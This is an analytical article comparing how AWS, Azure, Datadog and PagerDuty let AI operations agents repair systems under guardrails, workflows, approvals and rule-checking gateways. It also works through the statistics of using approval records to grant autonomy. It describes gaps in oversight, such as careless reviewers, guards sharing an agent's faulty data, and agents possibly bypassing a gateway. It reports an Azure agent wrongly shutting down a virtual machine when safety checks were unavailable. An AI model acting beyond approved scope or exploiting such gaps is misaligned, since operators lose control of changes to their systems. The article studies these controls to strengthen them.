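In Datadog, a single guardrail sets both whether an action is permitted and whether it needs approval. Customers can choose which resources a guardrail applies to by environment, such as staging or production, and by tag. Tags are labels that companies attach to resources, for example to show which team owns a service. Customers can start a guardrail from one of three templates.

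In the checkout example from Hsiao and colleagues, only the environment determines whether Bits needs approval to raise the memory limit. A mistake in staging might interrupt a few developers' work, but the same mistake in production could stop customers from paying.

Raising an application's memory limit can have side effects. On Kubernetes, changing the limit in a deployment normally replaces the running copies of the application with new ones. The higher limit also lets the application use memory that other applications on the same machine may need. An approver in production should consider whether the service can restart safely and whether the machine has memory to spare.

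One-click actions also need a guardrail. If a company has written a guardrail only for memory limits, an engineer there can't use the Approve button to make Bits roll back a release. They would have to roll it back themselves or ask someone to add a guardrail for rollbacks. Engineers can therefore approve only the kinds of repair that the company has already allowed.

Tags make it practical to write rules for a large system. A company with 300 services could tag the 40 that can restart without affecting customers and write one guardrail for all of them. When it adds another such service, it only has to apply the tag. But if someone mistakenly tags a payment service as safe to restart, Bits will apply the wrong rule to it. If that rule doesn't require approval, nobody will see a proposal that might reveal the error.

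A guardrail also needs the right level of detail. "Restart any service in staging" is easy to understand and maintain, but it may cover a service that several teams depend on for testing. Separate rules for each service avoid this problem but take more work to keep up to date. That work is easier to justify in production, where mistakes do more damage.

### How the three designs compare

The main differences are as follows:

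| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Datadog Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one click releases | One paused call, with temporary rights to the approved operation and resources | One proposed action, using the agent's standing rights or an administrator's borrowed rights | One suggested action that a guardrail covers |
| Who can widen the rules | The customer can broaden the role; AWS controls the supported list and the refusals | Administrators for the whole agent, authors for a custom agent, and any user for one conversation | People whom the company allows to edit its guardrails |
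| What approval can't override | The role, the supported list and the refusals | A global Deny rule, or a lack of rights on the part of both the agent and the administrator | The lack of a guardrail for the action |

AWS and Azure differ most when the agent lacks the rights to make a repair. In AWS, the approved call fails, and someone has to change the role or make the repair by hand. Azure lets an administrator lend the agent their own rights for the action. This can save time in an emergency, but it also lets the same person, perhaps under pressure, both approve a change and supply the access it needs.

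Whether the vendor or the customer is responsible for the limits depends on the product. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a server that has stopped responding. AWS blocks the deletion, whatever the customer's rules. Microsoft suggests that Azure customers ban delete commands, but an administrator has to create the rule. In Datadog, Bits could delete the server only if deletion were among its available actions and the customer had written a guardrail for it.

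AWS's approach protects customers who haven't thought carefully about deletion, but careful customers can't get an exception. For a company that routinely deletes and replaces thousands of identical servers, deleting a broken one may be the safest repair, but an engineer using AWS's agent still has to do it by hand. Azure and Datadog give customers more freedom to fit the rules to their systems, at the risk that a customer writes bad rules or forgets to write any.

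The products also differ in what they do when a customer sets up no rules. AWS's agent can't change the account, because it has no action role and agent actions are off. Datadog's one-click repairs don't work without a guardrail. Azure SRE Agent falls back on its run mode and default Reader access, so a global Ask or Deny rule is most useful if the administrator creates it before granting write access.

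## How do runbooks and workflows narrow what an agent may do?

A guardrail can restrict an agent to restarting one service, but the agent still has to judge whether a restart is the right repair. Operations teams have already made many of these judgments and written them into runbooks. An agent can read a runbook and work out what to do. A team can also turn the procedure into an automated workflow with fixed steps, so that the agent can only recommend or start the workflow.

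### Reading a procedure and starting one

A runbook might tell the engineer to restart the workers if the queue backs up, and to call the payments team if that doesn't help. An agent following it has to decide how long a queue counts as backed up, whether to restart the workers together or in turn, and how long to wait before calling anyone. The agent has to infer what an experienced engineer would know, and the runbook's author doesn't see what it infers.

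A workflow's author decides in advance how each step runs and whom to alert. For example, the workflow might restart workers one at a time, 60 seconds apart, and page the payments team after five minutes. The agent only has to judge whether the workflow suits the incident.

Rengifo, writing for the search and monitoring company Elastic, divides the work between Elastic's own tools in the same way. Agents reason over messy context, and workflows follow the same steps every time. An agent can start a workflow in the middle of a conversation, and a workflow can call an agent for analysis before its next step.

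| Decision | Runbook that the agent reads | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure suit this incident? | The model | The model |
| Which steps, and in what order? | The model, guided by the text | The workflow's author |
| Which exact commands? | The model | The workflow's author |
| What does the approver need to check? | The diagnosis and the commands | The diagnosis and what the workflow does |

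When an agent works from a text runbook, the approver is approving a command that the model has just written and that perhaps nobody has run before. Quoting the runbook beside the command can make it look better tested than it is. With a workflow, the approver confirms that one of the team's existing procedures suits the incident. They can skip reviewing the individual commands only if they know what the workflow does, but an engineer covering for another team at night may know only its name.

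Workflows can also go out of date. If a team moves its queue to a new system and forgets to update the workflow, the old steps will run anyway. An agent reading an outdated runbook might at least detect that it no longer matches the system.

### How PagerDuty's agent uses runbooks and past incidents

PagerDuty's SRE Agent relies on both runbooks and workflows. PagerDuty made the agent generally available on 30 October 2025, according to its *Platform Release Notes* (2025), and began calling it Paige in autumn 2026.

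According to *Paige (SRE Agent)*, PagerDuty's main documentation for the agent, teams can upload runbooks or connect Paige to the places where they keep them, such as Confluence and GitHub. If an alert contains a link to a runbook, Paige fetches it automatically. It also keeps a separate memory for each service, with the team's runbooks, summaries of past incidents, facts such as the cloud region, and a playbook of steps drawn from earlier repairs.

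PagerDuty's engineers trace this design to an incident that took almost three hours because people didn't connect it with their old notes on a similar failure. In a small experiment, they gave a prototype the alert, one relevant log line and the service's runbook. The prototype identified the failure immediately and proposed the same cleanup, quoting the runbook word for word. But the engineers had already picked out the right log line and runbook, which was the step that had failed in the original incident.

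PagerDuty recommends one runbook per service, organised by type of incident. Paige reads only the first 2,000 characters of an incident's notes and of an alert's custom details, so it won't read a warning against restarting the service if someone adds it at the end of a long note.

Teams can also encode a runbook as a skill, a set of custom instructions for a particular job. In a July engineering post, PagerDuty (2026) describes a skill for incidents in its own AI products. In one incident, a PagerDuty chat assistant had become worse at choosing the right analytics tool. Following the skill, the SRE Agent checked whether the assistant's measured performance had recovered, collected the failing requests, looked for patterns and searched recent code changes. It found a real but minor decline and recommended closing the incident with some follow-up work. A second skill kept the agent's code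 suggestions within limits the team had set.

A skill's written instructions make an investigation more consistent, but the model still interprets them, and text alone can't block a forbidden step. This poses little risk with Paige's five listed capabilities, because four look up incidents, services or their dependencies and the fifth adds a note to the incident. Repairs go through workflows and other automation.

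### What a responder approves in PagerDuty

An incident workflow is a set of actions that a customer configures in PagerDuty. According to PagerDuty's *Incident Workflows*, the customer can make it available for all services or only specific ones, so a workflow that restarts payment servers needn't be available during an incident affecting the company's blog.

PagerDuty's *Paige Recommended Workflows* sets out how the agent and the responder, PagerDuty's term for the person handling the incident, choose one:

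1. The responder clicks "Recommend a Workflow".
2. Paige compares the incident with all the configured workflows. If it finds a match in which it has high confidence, it shows that workflow and some alternatives, each with a brief reason.
3. The responder clicks "Run recommended workflow", or asks for a different one, such as a rollback.
4. The workflow runs, Paige confirms that it has run, and PagerDuty logs it in the incident's timeline.

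Each recommended workflow can run only once per incident. This stops Paige or a hurried responder from restarting a service repeatedly during one incident, but not across several.

*New enhancements to PagerDuty's SRE Agent* (Russo, 2026), a post on the company's blog, gives an example in which checkout errors have risen by 15%. The agent links the errors to a recent database migration, finds a slow database query that matches a pattern from three months earlier, and recommends the "Database Optimization Workflow". The responder clicks the button "after a quick gut check", and the delays disappear.

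An intuitive judgement may be enough for a workflow that the team has run many times, but in this example the evidence supports two explanations. If the migration caused the errors, the lasting repair might be to correct or reverse it, and an optimisation workflow could temporarily hide the problem. The responder would have to compare the two explanations to notice this, and the button makes it easy to skip that comparison.

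In the workflow procedure, Paige confirms only the run itself, but a workflow can finish without errors and still leave the service broken. Russo (2026), in *SRE Agent Enhancements*, describes how the agent also confirms that the fix worked, resolves the incident and writes a new runbook for next time.

The new runbook could repeat a mistake as easily as a good repair. In the earlier prod-api example, it might recommend another restart. PagerDuty advises teams to review a generated playbook for accuracy and completeness before they copy it to their knowledge base. That review doesn't cover Paige's memory, which the agent also updates when someone resolves an incident. Teams have to remember to inspect and correct that memory through a separate interface.

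### Paige's place on the on-call rota

In spring 2026 PagerDuty promised to have an agent respond first to incidents. PagerDuty's *The Path to Autonomous Operations* says the agent diagnoses incidents "before paging a human". Customers can add it to their schedules and to their escalation policies, which determine whom PagerDuty contacts and whom it tries next if nobody answers.

The current documentation describes the feature differently. According to PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, a manager or administrator adds Paige to a level of the escalation policy, and Paige starts investigating at the same time as PagerDuty pages the person on call. Paige doesn't replace that engineer, who should find a diagnosis and perhaps a recommended workflow waiting.

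This can wake people up, but it avoids the risk, described earlier for Azure, that an incident stops escalating before anyone has seen it. Even if Paige finds nothing useful, a person still hears about the fault.

A customer can also start the agent from an incident workflow, for instance when an incident meets certain conditions. PagerDuty's *Add SRE Agent as Virtual Responder* suggests beginning with high-urgency incidents to limit noise.

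### Which of PagerDuty's autonomous features have shipped?

In its spring announcement, PagerDuty also promised that customers would decide whether the agent acts on its own recommendations or waits for approval. It has since released many of the features surrounding that choice. Recommended workflows became available to all customers of its AI products on 3 June (PagerDuty, *SRE Agent Recommended Workflows now Generally Available*, 2026). On 31 July PagerDuty announced automatic investigations (*Trigger SRE Agent from Incident Workflows now Generally Available*, 2026) and opened the on-call feature to customers who sign up (*SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access*, 2026). It released skills on 21 September (*Platform Release Notes*, 2026).

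| Feature | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recommending a workflow for a person to run | Generally available |
| Starting an investigation automatically from a workflow | Generally available |
| Starting an investigation from an escalation policy | Early access |
| Following custom skills | Generally available |
| Carrying out a repair without sign-off | Advertised, but with no setting in Paige's documentation |

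The evidence for the last feature is promotional. *PagerDuty launches Paige AI agent & PD Labs in ANZ* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 4 November that Paige is designed to repair faults with human approval, or autonomously in lower-risk situations. PagerDuty's AWS Marketplace listing, *PD Reliability Platform*, also says customers can choose between a repair that Paige runs "end to end" and one that waits for sign-off. Neither source explains how a customer makes the choice or who decides which situations are lower-risk. Paige's documentation describes the button that a responder clicks.

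PagerDuty has previously described a feature as available before releasing it. In August, Russo listed permissions that limit the agent to particular teams as generally available, but the release notes give the date as 2 October. PagerDuty may therefore have already built the autonomous setting for some customers, or may still be finishing it. A buyer who needs the setting should ask to see it working.

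Perhaps few customers have tried any of this. Two people who reviewed the platform on AWS Marketplace in October and November said they weren't using its AI agents, although one planned to.

PagerDuty's product page, *Resolve incidents faster with SRE Agent*, says the agent runs "your approved automations". This could mean that a person approves each run, or that a team approves an automation once and the agent then decides when to run it.

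In their July post, PagerDuty's engineers list "pre-approved remediation processes" among their aims for AI incidents. For example, if an AI model responds too slowly, the system could switch temporarily to a fallback model the team has already approved, and leave other changes for working hours. They present this as a future step that requires first classifying incidents by type of failure.

Approving a process in advance is harder in one way than approving a repair at night, because the team has to judge the process for incidents that haven't happened yet. But the team has time to think and can test the process. Switching to the fallback model is a good candidate for advance approval because the team can measure the model's quality beforehand and switch back easily. A database repair whose effects depend on what else is running would be a worse candidate.

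PagerDuty's customers could already automate repairs without a language model. Automation Actions run prepared diagnostic or repair jobs when a responder presses a button. Customers can also run them automatically through Event Orchestration, PagerDuty's system of rules for incoming events, where a rule written by the customer selects the job. If Paige can start pre-approved workflows by itself, the model chooses the workflow, so the customer has to trust its diagnosis as well as the workflow.

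PagerDuty's *PD Automation Runner* introduces a program that customers install inside their own network, which outside services normally can't reach. In the company's example, the agent finds an unhealthy application on a private Kubernetes cluster and recommends a fix, a responder approves it, and the runner carries it out. The runner was in early access in September. The security team doesn't have to open an inbound connection, but a responder can now click in PagerDuty to change systems that an engineer previously had to log in to.

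### Azure response plans

Azure SRE Agent leaves more of the procedure to the model. In *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent*, Microsoft employee vyomnagrani (2025) explains that customers can upload a runbook or troubleshooting guide and the agent will create an execution plan from it. The agent also has built-in runbooks for common problems with Kubernetes, databases, virtual machines and other Azure services, so it may follow a procedure that the customer did not write.

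A response plan can send a class of incidents, such as database alerts, to a custom agent that has the team's runbook for them. The plan limits when the agent uses the runbook, but doesn't force the agent to follow it line by line. The customer can set a tighter limit by choosing the agent's tools. If the runbook only calls for reading measurements and restarting the database, the customer can leave out the tools for everything else.

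How well a response plan limits scope depends on how well it selects incidents. A filter for "database" in the title could also match a database fault caused by a broken network, and the agent would start with the wrong runbook. The model may detect the mismatch, but a fixed workflow would run its steps anyway.

Microsoft's *PagerDuty Incident Indexing* presents the Azure agent's ability to reason about each incident individually, instead of running a predefined workflow, as an advantage over PagerDuty's built-in automation. This helps with faults that no workflow covers, but it makes it harder for engineers to learn what their approval will do. An engineer who has run the same workflow ten times knows what approving it will do, while plans drafted by a model may differ in important ways from one incident to the next.

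Microsoft supplies a quickstart response plan for customers who send PagerDuty incidents to Azure. The plan handles P1 incidents, the most serious, in autonomous mode, and there is no equivalent plan for P2. Speed and caution both matter most in a critical incident, and Microsoft itself recommends Review mode for production. For PagerDuty's agent, by contrast, Russo lists major incidents among those that still need people. A company that accepts the quickstart plan would do well to change the mode or restrict the plan to P1 faults with a known, tested repair.

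### Approving a pull request

An agent can also leave the running system alone and propose a change to the code that defines it. Datadog's Bits can do this for faults in application code, as described earlier. AWS has published a sample pipeline that also covers infrastructure, in which DevOps Agent finds the cause and Kiro, AWS's coding tool, prepares the repair. AWS describes the process as follows:

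1. An alarm fires, and DevOps Agent investigates and writes a mitigation plan.
2. Once the plan is complete, the pipeline passes it to a build server, where a script turns it into a prompt.
3. Kiro edits the application code or the infrastructure template on a separate branch, with nobody present to answer questions.
4. Automatic checks examine the edit. If it passes, the pipeline opens a pull request with DevOps Agent's reasoning in the description.
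5. A developer reviews and merges the pull request, which starts the deployment.

Kiro works from a steering file, which plays much the same role as a text runbook. The file maps the code, explains how to tell an infrastructure problem from an application problem, and limits each repair to three files. Kiro may not add files or dependencies, delete anything, or edit protected files such as the build instructions and the steering file itself. If the prompt is ambiguous, Kiro should change nothing.

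Automatic checks enforce two of these rules by counting the changed files and looking for protected ones, so an edit that breaks either rule shouldn't reach a reviewer. AWS doesn't list a check for new dependencies or for guesses based on an ambiguous prompt, so those rules depend on the model following them.

The remaining checks confirm that Python code and configuration files have valid syntax. They can catch a missing bracket but not a change that looks sensible and makes the outage worse. AWS's list doesn't include running the application's own tests, which a customer who adapts the sample should probably add.

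Kiro is approved in advance to read, write, search and run shell commands, because nobody is there to confirm each action. AWS describes this as least privilege, which means granting only the access a job needs. But a shell can run almost any command, so the build server's permissions limit Kiro more than the list of approved tools does.

The developer who reviews the pull request has some advantages over someone approving a live command. They can read the exact change line by line, comment on it, ask a colleague and reverse it later through the same process. But the review can be slow, and AWS's promise of repairs in minutes rather than hours can be met only if a developer is available soon after the pull request appears.

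Merging the edit also triggers deployment. AWS CloudFormation, the service that applies the infrastructure template, replaces some resources when certain settings change. A one-line edit could therefore replace a database, and a reviewer who reads only that line might not realise it. DevOps Agent's session policies and its refusal to delete resources apply to the agent's direct actions, but here the deployment system makes the change with its own rights. The developer's review therefore has to catch mistakes that those limits would have blocked.

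The developer also has to judge the diagnosis. AWS reports up to 94% accuracy in finding root causes during the preview of DevOps Agent. Even at that rate, about one investigation in seventeen would end with the wrong cause, and Kiro could write a valid pull request based on it. The developer couldn't detect the error from the description alone, because it repeats the reasoning that led to the error.

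Better evidence would help reviewers judge an agent's repair by its effect as well as by the agent's explanation. The incident management company incident.io gives its coding agents simulated phones to test changes to its mobile app. The agents attach screenshots and a recording to the pull request, and a person decides whether the change is right (Ho, 2026, *We gave cloud agents a phone to QA*). The equivalent for an infrastructure repair might be a test in staging that recreates the fault and shows that the repair removes it.

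### Other ways to combine agents and procedures

Dynatrace, a monitoring company, has a workflow call the agent instead of having the agent choose a workflow. In its example, a problem that meets set conditions starts a fixed workflow, which posts a message that analysis is in progress and then calls the agent. The customer therefore decides when the agent runs and what happens beforehand. Dynatrace recommends starting with narrow conditions and widening them after checking the quality of the agent's output.

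Sheppard's *AI SRE* describes an agent from Splunk, another monitoring company, that writes a remediation plan and leaves the action to a person. The plan may recommend a configuration change, a rollback or a particular runbook. The person has to notice which kind of recommendation it contains, since a runbook may have a long record of use while a configuration change may be new.

Honeycomb (2026), which also sells monitoring software, instead has its agents work within set limits toward goals that a team defines. A goal such as keeping checkout fast leaves the model to choose the whole procedure, so the limits must restrict the agent's actions, as a runbook's steps otherwise would.

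Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that companies wrote essay-length prompts and runbooks to compensate for weaker models, and that these instructions can hold back better ones. Their agent, from the AI company Cognition, found and repaired every fault in SREGym, a benchmark based on real production incidents. At one customer, Reducto, it often repairs medium-severity problems itself, or opens and tests a pull request before paging an engineer to review it.

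That is good evidence that a capable model needs less help with diagnosis. But teams also use runbooks to record decisions that a model can't work out from logs, such as a ban on restarting the accounting system while finance closes the month's books. A benchmark that scores agents on finding and repairing faults doesn't test whether they obey such a ban. The team could drop its ten pages on reading the database's error messages and keep the one-line ban, preferably as a rule that the software enforces.

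## When do vendors advise dropping the approval step, and is a record of approvals good evidence for it?

Microsoft and Datadog both let customers drop approval for some repairs and keep it for others, and both suggest using past approvals to decide which. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode and watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. It then advises switching the triggers (response plans or scheduled tasks) for patterns they "consistently approve" to autonomous mode. Microsoft gave the same advice in March 2026, when response plans still defaulted to review mode. They now default to autonomous mode, so a customer has to select Review before the trial period can begin.

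Microsoft also recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents in staging or development, daily health checks and cost reports. The choice hardly matters for health checks and reports, because they mostly read data, which the agent can do without approval in either mode. It matters a great deal for production incidents, but the guidance on them is unclear, because Microsoft's advice about consistently approved patterns makes no exception for production. A cautious customer would use the trial period to drop approval only for repairs in staging.

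A trigger can also lead to more than one kind of repair. Microsoft says the same symptom might lead the agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another, and presents this as an advantage over scripts. But if a team approves twenty restarts under one response plan and then makes the plan autonomous, the agent can also take any other write action it chooses under that plan without approval. Microsoft's examples of write commands include resizing a virtual machine and assigning someone an access role. The team can prevent these other actions by giving the agent's account a custom role that allows only restarts.

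Hsiao and colleagues explain that once a team has approved the same class of fix several times, Datadog's Bits can recommend a looser guardrail so that it makes the repair automatically next time. In their example, a team keeps approving higher memory limits for applications that repeatedly crash and restart because their limits are too low. Bits prompts the team to allow the repair within a defined scope, and the team can still require approval for riskier resources or environments. When the problem returns, Bits makes the change and files a low-priority issue so that someone can review the diagnosis and the fix afterwards.

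Hsiao and colleagues don't say how many approvals count as "several". Azure customers have to look back over the agent's proposals to find a pattern, but Datadog's customers receive a recommendation, which a busy team might accept with no more thought than it gave the repairs. One protection is that platform engineers control the guardrails, while application engineers may be the ones approving repairs, so the recommendation can reach someone who didn't give those approvals.

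AWS's agent has no equivalent. When Takayama tested it in August, every write action needed an operator's approval each time it ran, even if an identical action had been approved before.

### The case for fewer approvals

Vendors argue for dropping the approval step mainly by pointing to repairs that a team already knows. In Microsoft's example, an investigation takes five minutes, and an engineer then spends another ten finding the resource in the Azure portal, clicking through the confirmations and checking the result. An approval button removes most of that work, but someone still has to press it, and at night the wait could be longer than the repair. Microsoft wants agents to run well-known fixes quickly so that engineers can go back to sleep. Hsiao and colleagues add that a platform team with fewer interruptions can spend its time on capacity planning and architecture, which prevent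 faults.

Routine approvals may also make people worse at reviewing. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, cites Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, as saying that people who approve actions one by one start to miss things over time. If so, engineers who have approved forty harmless restarts may make a worse decision on the next proposal, which could be a database change. If restarts didn't need approval, engineers might review the remaining proposals more carefully.

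Some limits remain without the approval step. Microsoft's agent refuses delete and remove commands in either mode and sends the user to the Azure portal. A customer's own rule against deletions is therefore a second safeguard, useful mainly for tools that the built-in block might not cover. The agent also won't run commands on Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys, or change a resource with a read-only lock. Microsoft recommends granting write access to a single resource first, such as a test server, which limits the damage the agent can do with or without approval.

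These are good reasons to automate a familiar repair with a small scope, but they are weaker evidence that the agent will choose that repair at the right time. A team may have restarted a service safely for years, but an engineer decided each time that a restart was appropriate. In autonomous mode the agent makes that decision, so the team needs evidence about the agent's diagnoses as well as about restarts. Microsoft and Datadog both suggest using approvals as this evidence, on the assumption that a proposal was sound if a person approved it.

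### What goes into an approval rate

The approval rate is the share of proposals that people approve, and it depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent. Three quantities determine it:

- *e* is the share of proposals that are faulty, meaning that a careful engineer with all the evidence would refuse them.
- *d* is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewers catch and deny.
- *f* is the share of sound proposals that the reviewers deny by mistake.

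Sound proposals make up 1 − e of the total, and reviewers approve 1 − f of those. Faulty proposals make up e, and reviewers approve the 1 − d that they fail to catch. Adding the two kinds of approval gives the approval rate, A:

A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposals are faulty and that reviewers approve every sound one. If they catch 40% of the faulty proposals, they approve the 95% of all proposals that are sound and another 3% that are faulty, so the approval rate, A, is 98%. If they catch 90%, they approve only 0.5% that are faulty, and A is 95.5%. The less careful team's approval rate is 2.5 points higher, even though it lets through six times as many faulty repairs.

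The same problem affects unbroken runs of approvals. If the proposals are independent, the chance that a team denies none of 40 is A^40, or about 45% for the team that catches 40% of faults and 16% for the team that catches 90%. An unbroken run is therefore almost three times as likely from the careless team. If the two kinds of team were equally likely to begin with, the chance that a team with 40 straight approvals is the careless kind is about 74%.

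The table adds a better agent and a much worse one. The numbers in all four rows are hypothetical and are based on the assumption that reviewers never deny a sound proposal.

| Faulty proposals (e) | Share of those caught (d) | Approval rate (A) | Chance of 40 straight approvals | Faulty repairs approved per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99.1% | 70% | 1 |
| 5% | 90% | 95.5% | 16% | 5 |
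| 5% | 40% | 98% | 45% | 30 |
| 20% | 40% | 92% | 4% | 120 |

Forty approvals in a row are some evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time would rarely get them, even if reviewers missed most of its mistakes. But the record barely distinguishes a very good agent with careful reviewers, which would have a 70% chance of forty straight approvals, from a mediocre agent with careless reviewers, which would have a 45% chance. A team deciding whether to drop approval most needs to make that distinction.

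At the extreme, reviewers may be no more likely to deny a faulty proposal than a sound one. Then d equals f, and the formula reduces to A = 1 − f, which does not depend on the agent's fault rate. For example, a person who approves everything without reading it will produce a perfect record for any agent.

A lower approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, either. The team that catches only 40% of faults would also approve 95.5% of proposals if it wrongly denied about 2.6% of the sound ones, perhaps because it distrusted the agent or didn't understand the repair.

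Moving to autonomous mode adds more faulty repairs for the careful team than for the careless one. With 1,000 proposals and a 5% fault rate, 50 faulty repairs will run once nobody reviews them. That is up from 5 for the careful team and from 30 for the careless team, whose approvals were preventing fewer than half of the faulty repairs. There is a good case for dropping approvals that nobody reads, since they delay every repair and stop few bad ones. But that case rests on how little the review achieves. The agent may still be too unreliable to run alone, and the careless team cannot tell from its approvals whether it is.

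The calculation for 40 proposals also treats each approval as a separate judgment, but one approval may lead to the next. In Microsoft's prod-api example, the agent lists the successful restart in January among its reasons for another. An engineer who approves the second restart gives the agent one more success to cite. Forty approvals could then amount to one judgment, made in January and repeated since. Repeated approvals can even be a warning sign. If a team keeps approving more memory for the same application, the earlier increases didn't last, and the application may have a leak that more memory won't fix.

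### Counting harmless repairs instead

A team could count the outcomes of the repairs instead of the approvals. This is better evidence, because whether a repair causes an outage doesn't depend on how closely anyone read the proposal, but harmless runs accumulate slowly.

Suppose that 40 approved repairs all ran without harm. If each run has a chance *h* of causing harm, the chance of 40 harmless runs is (1 − h)^40, which falls to 5% when h is about 7%. The team can therefore rule out harm rates above roughly 7% with 95% confidence. The true rate may well be far lower, but 40 runs are too few to show that.

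The trial that Microsoft suggests is also likely to produce fewer than forty repairs. A fault that occurs twice a week will produce eight repairs in four weeks, and eight harmless runs are consistent with a harm rate as high as 31%. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 harmless runs, which would take nearly three years at that pace.

A small risk per run matters more when the agent runs often. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said at the company's re:Invent conference that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is nearer 37%. This assumes that one error spoils the whole task, which is too pessimistic for many repairs, since an engineer can often reverse them. But the arithmetic applies to any repair that runs repeatedly. If a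 restart does harm 1% of the time and runs twice a week, the chance of at least one harmful restart within a year is about 65%.

A company could reasonably accept a 7% harm rate in staging but not for a payment database, where the harm is more serious. Datadog's limited scope is therefore a more persuasive reason to drop the approval step than its count of approvals. A team can judge that a mistaken repair would do little harm even if it doesn't know exactly how often the agent makes mistakes.

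The trial period may also be unrepresentative, because two to four weeks could pass without a sales peak, a major release or a failure of the monitoring tools that the agent relies on. A restart that is harmless on an ordinary day could drop thousands of orders during a sale. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, part of the record describes an agent that the customer no longer uses.

And some harm doesn't show up in the count, such as a memory leak that each restart hides.

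### Microsoft's plan to judge each action separately

Microsoft's engineers have proposed basing autonomy on something other than how often people approved similar repairs before. In an August 2026 article on the agent's design, Microsoft says its current production policy lets the agent read without asking, requires approval before every write, and bars it from deleting. The engineers consider this policy safe but crude, because it treats all changes alike. The policy is also stricter than Microsoft's advice to customers, who may drop approval for a trigger after a few weeks.

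Under the plan, a separate guard, outside the agent's own reasoning, would score each proposed action before it runs. The guard would consider three inputs:

| Input | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restarting a machine | Deallocating it, which shuts it down and releases its hardware |
| Target | A disposable test machine | A system that production depends on |
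| Evidence | Proof that the machine has stopped responding | A check that is missing or that the model has made up |

Low-risk actions with up-to-date evidence would go ahead, but an action would wait for a person if its target is critical or the evidence is insufficient. Microsoft is still building this and calls it the least settled part of its design.

The guard's evidence input is its main improvement over a record of approvals. A record shows that a restart was acceptable earlier, when the monitoring data was presumably available. The guard would check whether the evidence for this restart is current and whether anything else confirms it. Microsoft's agent once wrongly shut down a virtual machine after some of its safety checks became unavailable. Even a long history of approved shutdowns wouldn't have shown that a check was missing that day.

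The guard might miss some faulty actions, as reviewers do, and hold back some sound ones. Microsoft gives no figures for either error. If the guard relies on the same faulty measurement as the agent, it may confirm the agent's mistake, so its usefulness depends heavily on what counts as confirmation.

If the guard works, it would also change what reviewers see. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 proposed repairs are faulty, and that the guard clears 800, including 5 of the faulty ones. Reviewers then see the remaining 200, of which 45, or 22.5%, are faulty. If they catch 90% of those 45, they would approve about 80% of what they see, and between nine and ten faulty repairs would run in total.

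That is worse than the 5 bad proposals that would run if the same careful reviewers looked at all 1,000, but much better than the 30 that would run if reviewing 1,000 proposals tired people so much that they caught only 40% of the bad ones. The plan therefore improves safety only if a shorter queue leads to closer reading. The approval rate would have fallen from 98% to 80%, and a manager who used it to measure the agent's quality would wrongly conclude that the agent had become worse.

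### AWS Greenlight

AWS wants people to approve rules instead of individual actions. On 1 December 2026 it launched a preview of Greenlight, which is for AI agents in general, not just operations agents. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS did so because most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and many users feel that the constant waiting defeats the purpose of automation.

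Greenlight relies on automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. AWS already uses the technique to determine who can reach a customer's resources and whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, sets out how it works for agents:

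1. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default, and the team chooses which ones to allow.
2. The team selects source material, such as runbooks, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for routes by which the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and decides whether to approve it.
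5. A gateway or a sandbox outside the agent checks every tool call against the approved rules and blocks any call that breaks them.

Frank Dickson, an analyst whom CBINEWS interviewed, explains that Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. For example, an operations team might allow the agent to restart a checkout server only if a health check earlier in the same task found it unresponsive. Before a rule takes effect, the software searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that would break it. A proof covers every case that the rules describe, which no number of tests or harmless restarts can do, because they show only that the agent behaved in the cases that came up.

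In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), an AWS director says that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This claim is about obeying rules, and an agent can obey every rule and still choose the wrong repair. Garman's agent has a 0.1% error rate per step. If half of its errors break a rule, and it recovers perfectly whenever Greenlight blocks it, its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises only from 37% to 61%, because the other half of the errors still occur.

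The proof also depends on what the agent's tools report. Dickson's example is an identity check that wrongly returns "verified", an error the proof can't detect. In the checkout example, a faulty health check could report that a working server had stopped responding, and the rule would then permit the restart. But Greenlight would stop an agent that skipped the check, which is close to what Microsoft wants from its evidence input. A rule can also fail because of spelling, since one that names a server in one form won't cover the same name in another. Some questions also have no conclusive answer.

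Dickson also objects more broadly that mathematics can prove a set of rules consistent but can't prove it right. Many companies keep their policies in old folders, in the memories of long-serving staff, or in exceptions that nobody has written down. Bellamkonda notes that security, legal and finance teams may all have to agree on a rule before anyone can enforce it, and that the rule has to be precise. "Never restart two checkout servers at once" is precise enough, but a person still has to interpret a rule like "Be careful with the database during busy periods."

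Bellamkonda would also ask AWS what happens when an agent attempts something no rule covers. Greenlight blocks tools the team hasn't allowed, but an allowed tool may be able to do many things. An operations team would want an unforeseen repair to go to the on-call engineer, because blocking it could prolong an outage and letting it run could cause one.

Greenlight doesn't yet replace approval in any of the operations agents. Datadog is among its early users, but Bits still follows Datadog's own guardrails, and AWS still requires a click for each repair its own agent makes. A company that builds its own repair agent could use Greenlight now, provided every action passes through the gateway or the sandbox. Dickson points out that AWS checks the gateway the customer names but doesn't confirm that the agent has no way around it.

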